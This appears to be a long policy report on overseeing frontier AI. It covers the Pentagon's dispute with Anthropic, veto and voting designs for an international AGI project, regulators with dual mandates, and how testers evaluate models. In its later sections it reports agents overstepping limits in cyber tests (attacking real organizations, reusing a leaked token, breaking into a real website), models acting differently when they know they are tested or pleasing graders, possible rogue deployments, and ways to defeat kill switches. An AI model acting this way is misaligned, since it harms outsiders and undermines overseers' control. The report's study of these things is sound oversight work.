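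MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. That would have been a clear use of directive power, whereas a dissatisfied customer normally buys from someone else.

Days later, on February 27 and March 3, the administration applied a different kind of pressure when Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts. A customer that can take away a supplier's other customers can influence what the supplier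 makes. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had given the company no notice or chance to respond. She added that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

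The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on the other statute. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, regardless of motive.

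That ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

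Under both rulings, the Pentagon may choose not to buy Claude. The courts were deciding how much further it could go, and their answers so far depend on the statute.

The number of developers affected both sides' bargaining power. Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier. If one project supplied all frontier AI, the military would have no other supplier when it refused, so the government would have a much stronger reason to compel it.

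By June, the administration was Anthropic's opponent in court and also controlled whether the company could sell its newest models. There is no public evidence that the Commerce Department acted because of the Pentagon dispute. Published criteria and written reasons would have made it easier to rule out that motive.

### Giving the veto to several countries

Dividing a veto among several governments is one way to keep it from serving only one. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would do this by having its nine founding countries share kill switches and encrypted weights.

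The designers would have to choose how many countries it takes to halt the project. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 10 percent chance in any year of wanting a halt for a bad reason, such as extracting a concession, and a 60 percent chance of recognizing a real emergency and acting on it. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Countries needed for a halt | Chance of an unjustified halt in a year | Chance of a halt in a real emergency |
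|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 73% |

The inputs are invented, and the countries would not decide independently, because allied governments share intelligence and pressure one another. Still, requiring a few countries to agree to a halt looks better than requiring one or a majority. It also makes it harder for a country to use its veto to bargain. A country that can stop the project alone can threaten to do so unless it gets early access to a model, but if a halt takes three countries, it has to find two partners.

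Dividing a stored model's weights among the nine countries would keep the United States from taking the copy and running it alone. If decrypting the model requires parts from any six countries, four can block its use by withholding theirs. The founders would still need the kill switches to stop a model that is already running.

A kill switch may fail just when other countries need it, since a government that seizes a data center can cut the cable that carries the shutdown signal. Under Bostrom's scheme, the computers would run only while they received regular signed messages, so cutting the cable would stop them. But an ordinary communications failure would stop them too, and a host government with enough time might replace the parts that check the messages.

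MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse to accept kill switches at all. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would limit the harm one country could do but also weaken the veto, because a country that owned 5 percent of the chips could slow the project slightly but not stop it.

All of these devices depend on other countries noticing that something is wrong, and none lets a country decide what the project trains or whom the model serves.

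### Who would direct Intelsat for AGI?

The project's members would vote on those decisions in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. The draft treaty reserves 10 percent for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Countries and companies that join later could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

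Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make or block them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include choosing the company that builds AGI, releasing a model or its weights, amending the treaty, and setting limits on the principles the AI must follow. One such limit should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

If all the equity votes, the United States needs almost 15 more percentage points to pass a major decision. The other founders together hold 15%, just enough to raise its 52% to 67%. The United States could therefore block any decision, and the other members could block a major one.

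But the draft treaty gives companies no votes, and it does not specify whether the reserved 10 percent carries votes. It also does not specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity or only of voting equity. If only voting equity counts, the American share can rise well above 52 percent.

| Equity that does not vote | Equity that votes | American share of the vote | Two-thirds alone? |
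|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| The reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| The 23% on sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

If the reserved shares vote, companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points to give the United States two-thirds, which seems unlikely. If the reserved shares don't vote, 12 points would be enough. The United States might also start with two-thirds, because nobody would vote the shares on sale until someone bought them. During that time, it could choose the developer and amend the treaty, including its voting rules, without any other country's agreement.

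Forethought's summary of the plan includes a second test that would prevent this. A major decision would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, so the United States would have to persuade five others regardless of how the equity was counted. The draft treaty omits this test, and restoring it would matter more than adjusting the percentages.

Even then, the United States would keep considerable power to direct development. Approving a large training run outside the project is not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would decide it. The United States could approve an American company's run and refuse a similar one in Japan without having to explain the difference.

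## Can one agency both promote AI and regulate it?

An overseer with a carefully limited veto may still fail to use it, especially if the same officials must also help the industry grow. An agency has a dual mandate when the law requires it both to promote an industry and to regulate it. Legislatures have created many dual mandates and changed several after accidents.

Jay Clayton, who has led the Trump administration's work on AI since October 2026, thinks promoting AI and regulating it are compatible. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he told CNBC on September 30, according to Asianet Newsable. He also cited the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he chaired from 2017 to 2020, as an agency that promoted both investment and investor protection.

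### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and named Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence, to chair it. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI" and had ordered federal agencies to adopt it the week before. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the other members.

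The Force has both goals. Trump said it coordinates the federal effort to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Politico obtained the charter, and N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* describes it in Croatian. The Force must report on cybersecurity, standards for advanced models, threats to civil liberties and the possible effects of excessive regulation. It must also recommend how government and companies should prepare for and respond to threats. Wiles can extend its work or transfer its functions to another agency.

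The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That started a 120-day period that ends around February 12, 2027. Members asked the President's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI czar, will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael heads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that, according to the White House, members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

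Clayton calls government the "cop on the beat" but also says it should not hold developers back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The first test of this position involved Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The leaders did not announce a penalty and are still considering whether to make reporting mandatory.

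The Force has not yet delivered its main report. Its most specific public result so far is a timetable for the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from a December 3 White House statement. Each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

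Eastern Eye describes the Force as a coordinator rather than a conventional regulator. Clayton says that the FTC or the Justice Department would punish wrongdoing. But National Law Review reports that the Justice Department task force that coordinates this enforcement also advises on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they bring charges, so people whose job includes promoting AI could learn of a case against an AI company in advance.

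### Agencies that had both jobs

Clayton's history is accurate. From 1926, federal law required the Commerce Department both to foster air commerce and to make flying safer, and Congress gave the FAA similar duties in 1958. Flying became much safer under this arrangement. But he left out what happened in 1996. Some other industries whose regulator also promoted them did worse.

| Agency | Source of the two jobs | Event that led to criticism | Change |
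|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Disputes over reactor safety in the early 1970s | A 1974 law moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| FAA | Federal Aviation Act of 1958 | ValuJet crash, May 1996 (110 deaths) | A 1996 law cut back the duty to promote |
| US Minerals Management Service | Offshore leasing law, and a 1982 order that created the agency | Deepwater Horizon explosion, April 2010 (11 deaths) | The Interior Secretary ordered a split into three bodies |
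| Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | A 2001 reorganization that put it in the industry ministry | Fukushima accident, March 2011 | A 2012 law created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority |
| IAEA | Its 1956 statute | Long-running criticism, with no single event | None |

The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors and also paid for much of the research behind them. In 1965 its experts updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident, raising the estimated deaths from 3,400 to as many as 45,000. The commission did not release the update until 1973. Public hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of its own researchers doubted whether the emergency cooling systems would work. Its chairman, James Schlesinger, had already told the industry to stop expecting the commission to fight its political battles. Safety was only one reason Congress split the commission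 in 1974. Congress acted during an energy crisis, and the split also created an agency for energy research.

In the ValuJet crash, a fire broke out among oxygen generators that a contractor had packed wrongly and sent as cargo. Accident investigators had urged the FAA in 1988 to require fire detection and suppression in such cargo holds, but the FAA declined because of the cost. In February 1996, FAA staff drafted a memo suggesting that ValuJet should have to requalify for its certificate, but the airline was still flying when the crash happened in May. Within days, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña called the airline safe, although nobody yet knew the cause of the crash. The FAA grounded the airline five weeks later.

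The Minerals Management Service sold offshore drilling rights, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and inspected the rigs. A presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill found in 2011 that revenue had come before safety at the agency for years. Former directors of the service told the commission that royalty questions had taken up most of their time. About 60 inspectors covered some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

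In Japan, the ministry that promoted nuclear power also controlled the nuclear regulator's staff and budget. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made. It found that the regulator and the plant's owner, Tepco, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electric power, but neither had made sure that the plant could survive one. The regulator had also helped promote nuclear power directly, asking a power company in 2007 to plant favourable questions at a public meeting.

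The IAEA still both promotes nuclear power and inspects for secret bomb programmes. Combining these duties may cause less trouble there because a secret bomb programme also harms the civil industry, so the agency's inspectors and promoters want the same outcome. Its safety standards for power stations are mostly advice, and national regulators issue the licences. Governments agreed on a different principle for those regulators in the Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994), which they negotiated at the IAEA. The convention, which Japan had ratified long before the Fukushima accident, requires each member to keep its regulator effectively separate from anyone who promotes nuclear power.

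### How promotion can weaken regulation

An agency can usually count what it does for an industry, such as permits, revenue or new factories, but not the accidents it prevented. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when two tasks compete for someone's time and others can measure only one, rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the other, even if the other matters more.

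Suppose an agency's director moves some inspectors to the permit office. Within a year, permits rise by a fifth, while the annual chance of a disaster rises from 1 percent to 2 percent. If the director stays for four years, the chance of leaving without a disaster falls only from 96 percent to 92 percent. But over 30 years, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 26 percent to 45 percent. Even an honest director who takes no bribes has a reason to make this change, because the director gets credit for the permits and will probably be gone before anyone notices the added risk.

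Staff and money can have the same effect. Officials who promote an industry form friendly contacts with companies that may later offer them jobs. Japan's industry ministry counted 68 former officials who had joined power companies over 50 years. If an agency's budget depends on how much the industry produces, a regulator that slows production also cuts its own budget. Separating promotion from regulation doesn't remove these pressures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no promotional duty, but nearly all its budget comes from fees paid by nuclear companies, and its engineers can still go to work for them.

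An agency that promotes an industry also has more to lose from bad news, because announcing a fault is embarrassing after years of telling the public that reactors are safe. In 2000, an engineer told Japanese officials that Tepco had concealed cracks in its reactors. The regulator gave Tepco his name, and the public didn't learn of the cracks for two years. A separate regulator may also want to hide a fault it missed, but it has less reason to protect the whole industry's reputation.

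These pressures are weaker if the people in danger are also the customers. People who expect a crash don't fly, so an official who wants more flights has a reason to prevent crashes. Much the same applies to the SEC, because people who expect fraud don't invest. The SEC's duty is also narrower than Clayton implies. Under a 1996 law, it has to consider whether certain rules will promote efficiency, competition and capital formation, as well as protect investors. Even this narrower duty can limit investor protection. In 2011, a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that would have helped shareholders nominate directors, because the agency had not analysed the economic effects well enough.

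A chatbot that gives its user bad advice harms a customer, as a plane crash does, but a test agent that breaks into another company harms an outsider, much as an offshore oil spill harms fishermen who never bought anything from the driller. Helping AI companies find customers gives an agency little reason to make them careful about harm to outsiders.

### Does splitting an agency help?

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of public administration, compared federal programmes using scores that the White House budget office assigned under President George W. Bush. Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored worse on average than both agencies that only regulated and agencies that did not regulate.

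That gives critics of dual mandates only modest support. The scores measure how well officials thought a programme was managed and met its stated goals, not how many accidents it prevented. Legislators may also give several jobs to one agency because the problem is difficult, in which case any agency might have struggled.

Carrigan then examined the Minerals Management Service and found that its structure explained less than most people assumed. Royalty collectors and drilling regulators already worked in separate divisions, so the royalty office's well-known scandals are weak evidence of how inspectors treated BP's well. Presidents and Congresses of both parties had wanted more offshore oil for decades, and President Obama proposed opening new areas to drilling three weeks before the explosion. The service had given these politicians what they wanted, and a separate safety agency would have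 answered to them too.

The Interior Secretary created the service in an earlier reform, partly because a federal commission found in 1982 that the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, was failing to collect royalties that oil companies owed. The new agency then focused so much on revenue that safety suffered, according to the commission that investigated Deepwater Horizon. Reformers tend to correct the most recent failure, and their changes may lead to a different one.

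Carrigan also warns that a split has drawbacks when the jobs depend on each other. Officials who decide where companies may drill need to know what the safety inspectors know. After a split, that information has to pass between agencies with different managers and priorities. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new offshore safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

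Other splits also had mixed results. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened. A presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new agency, which had inherited its staff from its predecessor. In 2024, Congress told the agency to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. A regulator can therefore come under pressure to promote an industry even when promotion is no longer its job.

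The 1996 change to the FAA's duties was too small to test whether an agency regulates better without a duty to promote its industry. Congress made safety the highest priority and replaced a duty to encourage "air commerce" with one to encourage the "safety of air commerce". But the FAA still has to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, and the legislators who negotiated the bill wrote that they did not intend to change how the agency worked. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. Congress had also allowed the FAA to delegate much of the work of certifying aircraft to Boeing employees. The FAA relied on them because Boeing had the expertise and its own staff was limited, and a different mission statement would not have changed that.

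Japan gives the best evidence for separation. Its new authority has its own commissioners, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 it rejected a reactor restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. By the end of that year, only 14 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident had restarted, though courts and local opposition also caused delays. But the accident had also changed Japanese politics, so the stricter regulation is not due to the new structure alone.

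The record suggests that failure is somewhat more likely when one agency both promotes and regulates an industry, which is a reason to avoid the arrangement in a new field. It also suggests that separating the two roles helps if elected leaders want a strict regulator and fund one, which is a reason not to expect much from just moving the same few officials to a new agency.

### CAISI and the Commerce Department

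The United States is now moving its AI testing center, which the Commerce Department created in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since Trump's order on terminology it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center tests models that companies agree to share. In 2025 the department also gave it a promotional duty, guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

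CAISSI can't license or fine anyone, so the danger is that it will withhold bad results. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and that Congress asked in August why it had stopped. It has no permanent director. One lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

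The conflict is larger in the agency's parent, the Commerce Department, which helps American companies sell abroad and also decides which sales to forbid. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Its agents had also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed the proper procedure, and sending the case to prosecutors may mean it took the matter seriously. But an agency with no interest in chip sales would face less suspicion. The department also suspended Fable 5 in June, so its dual role has not always made it lenient.

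The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would answer to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were already reporting informally to a White House office by November.

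The move shortens the chain of command but doesn't separate testing from promotion, because the President wants America to lead in AI at least as much as the Commerce Department does. Critics fear that officials could soften the test findings to please the industry. Some people expect the move to bring the testers more attention and money, and they may be right, since a small office inside a large department is easy to ignore.

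Requiring CAISSI to publish its findings would probably help more than moving it elsewhere in government. The Associated Press compares it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash cars and share the results with the public. That agency also sits inside a larger department, but people would notice if it stopped publishing crash results. Congress could require CAISSI to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Congress could also give the director a fixed term.

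### The European AI Office

The European Commission combines the two jobs more openly. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In 2024, the Commission set up units within the office for regulation, for safety, for innovation, and for excellence in AI and robotics. The office helps European developers obtain computing power and also checks whether developers comply with the law.

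Carrigan's point about coordination is somewhat persuasive here. The innovation staff can warn the regulators that a rule is unclear, and both groups need people who understand current models. European developers are also mostly behind the frontier, so the office often promotes different companies from those whose most dangerous models it examines. That makes the office less likely to be too lenient with American companies, though it could lead the office to be too lenient with a European one.

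The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially. It does not similarly guarantee the AI Office's independence from the rest of the Commission, which also has to consider trade and growth. Two outside checks partly make up for this. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and the EU's Court of Justice can review fines, but neither can force the Commission to open a case it would rather avoid.

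### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment and spreading the use of AI. In February 2025, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services on the same day it renamed the institute, which had been called the AI Safety Institute. The same minister therefore wants Anthropic's help and employs the people who look for faults in its models.

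The institute has no power to block a release, so its place in the department can't lead to a lenient licence. Its reliance on developers to give it access voluntarily may matter more, because a company that dislikes a report can share less next time. Its much larger budget gives it some protection, since it can hire experts and publish research that outsiders can judge. If Parliament later gives it enforcement powers, the case for taking it out of the department will be much stronger, because a minister who hoped to announce a new data center could then have a reason to delay an order against the company building it.

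### Who should receive incident reports?

The Super Intelligence Force's most practical task is to design a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. Michael, who is in charge of it, works for the Pentagon, which buys AI from these companies and is fighting Anthropic in court. A company may hesitate to report an embarrassing fault to a customer that could use it in a contract dispute, even if Michael doesn't intend to do so.

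Aviation offers a better model than the one Clayton cited. In 1975 the FAA set up a programme for pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, but pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports. It removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which neither promotes nor regulates airlines, investigates crashes and can publicly blame the FAA, as it did after the ValuJet crash.

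Promotion and safety grew together in American aviation, but people outside the FAA collected much of the information about safety problems. If Wiles transfers the Force's functions to another agency in February, she could send the reporting system to one that does not buy or sell AI and has no duty to promote it.

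## Must a regulator build frontier models to understand them?

An agency that receives incident reports also has to understand them. OpenAI's staff saw evidence of their agents' behaviour in July 2026 and misread it, so a regulator with less experience might do worse. The 1946 consultants thought that only people who did the dangerous work could police it. If that is true of AI, a regulator has to become a developer, and a country can't separate oversight from development.

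Regulators can learn about a model in at least six ways, which form a rough ladder of cost and difficulty.

| Capacity | What an overseer can learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading developers' reports | What the developer noticed and chose to disclose | A few expert readers |
| Testing through an interface | What customers can get the model to do | Testers, test tasks and computing |
| Testing with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | The developer's cooperation and a secure test site |
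| Working inside the developer | How the company trains, uses and monitors models that outsiders can't see | Months of specialists' time, and limits on what they can publish |
| Training experiments on smaller models | What causes a behaviour, and whether a test would detect it | Thousands to a few million dollars of computing per experiment |
| Training frontier models | How the newest methods behave at full scale | More than $100 million per run, and one more developer to watch |

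### Reading developers' reports

A careful reader can find weak reasoning in a risk report without using a model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

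Readers can't assess what a company leaves out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

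This problem is cheap to fix. A legislature could entitle the regulator to the private version of every such report.

### Testing finished models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does not train frontier models but has tested their cyber skills since 2023. It uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, like the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

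Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them in April 2026. But a real attack requires many skills in sequence, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to fully taking it over. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across them. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

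The simulation was easier than a real attack in that nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model's performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

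Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds 7 percent of the time and one that succeeds 65 percent of the time could each plausibly finish three times out of ten. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance alone could explain the higher score, but the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. A regulator that tests each product once, just before launch, would miss such jumps.

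More attempts, larger budgets and simulated defenders would address most of these difficulties. None of them resulted from AISI never having trained a frontier model.

### Testing with safeguards removed

When a model refuses to write an attack, a tester with ordinary access can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards are blocking it. Someone who gets around the refusal will find out before the tester does. Testers therefore ask developers to switch off some safeguards, including classifiers.

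AISI did this with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. It tested whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack unprompted, reaching a target by corrupting software that the target relies on. AISI reported on September 28 that Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such attacks on simulated off-limits targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

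OpenAI's test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, had ranked the two models in the opposite order. The tests differ, so both results may be right, but anyone with only OpenAI's result would have thought Astra was much better at staying within its limits. AISI corrected that impression with early access and a well-designed simulation.

Removing safeguards makes the testing itself more dangerous. In July, AISI ran one cyber exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol with its cyber classifiers off. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, but had not told them which uses were allowed. OpenAI (2026) describes how Sol reused an access token that another company's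 agent had left in public view. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the exercise began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had a different accident. It told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The exercise's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real website.

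A government tester can cause the kind of harm it exists to prevent, even if it never trains a model. The rules on containment and monitoring that apply to developers should apply to the tester too.

### Working inside a developer

Some questions concern models that no outsider can use. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a person-year over the eleven weeks.

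Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the amount of compute used in training, records of how much staff used AI agents, and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and, with much less certainty, attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

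Outsiders could not have measured the pace of AI progress well from public models. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, points out that the public data fit a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise steady progress. The data no longer fit that pattern once METR includes the internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

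METR also had access to the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May. METR found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

The Anthropic study is good evidence that an overseer can answer a hard question about frontier development without building frontier models itself. METR looked for bottlenecks that might soon slow progress and found no significant ones. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject best. People who had recently managed large training runs might have known sooner which explanations to believe, so the study also gives some support to the view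 that a regulator should build frontier models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so the public has to take much of the result on trust. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show competitors how to speed up. That worry is reasonable, but it would apply much less to a regulator that read the full version and kept it secret.

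### Where measurement fails

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in 2025 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview in 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, because its current tasks can't measure them well. A change in its statistical method in March had already lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. A regulator that banned models above a 20-hour horizon would be enforcing a limit that nobody can measure reliably. METR needs longer tasks to fix this, and building a frontier model would not supply them.

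Models can also recognize when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it expects a test, it will pass, and testers will learn very little from its score. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the organization's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that awareness of being evaluated changes how models behave. Apollo also found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to want over what users ask for. One remedy is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work inside the company, but outside testers can't see those records.

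Testing a finished model also comes too late to prevent harm that occurs during training. A tester given only the finished model could not have prevented the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged in training, and might not have learned of them.

The fourth limit is that AISI and METR can examine only what developers agree to share, except for models whose weights anyone can download. CAISI, the American testing center, needed no permission to evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 because it could download them, but it can't download Astra or Claude.

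### Outside evaluators with a desk

The companies' answer is embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei proposed this on September 12 and committed Anthropic to it, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools, broadly matching what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, and that Anthropic can redact only limited categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. These terms are better than those of the acceleration study, a separate project in which Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR can also say whether it thinks a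 redaction was justified.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators, with METR alone at the top. At the lowest level, organizations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

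- Apollo Research studies whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

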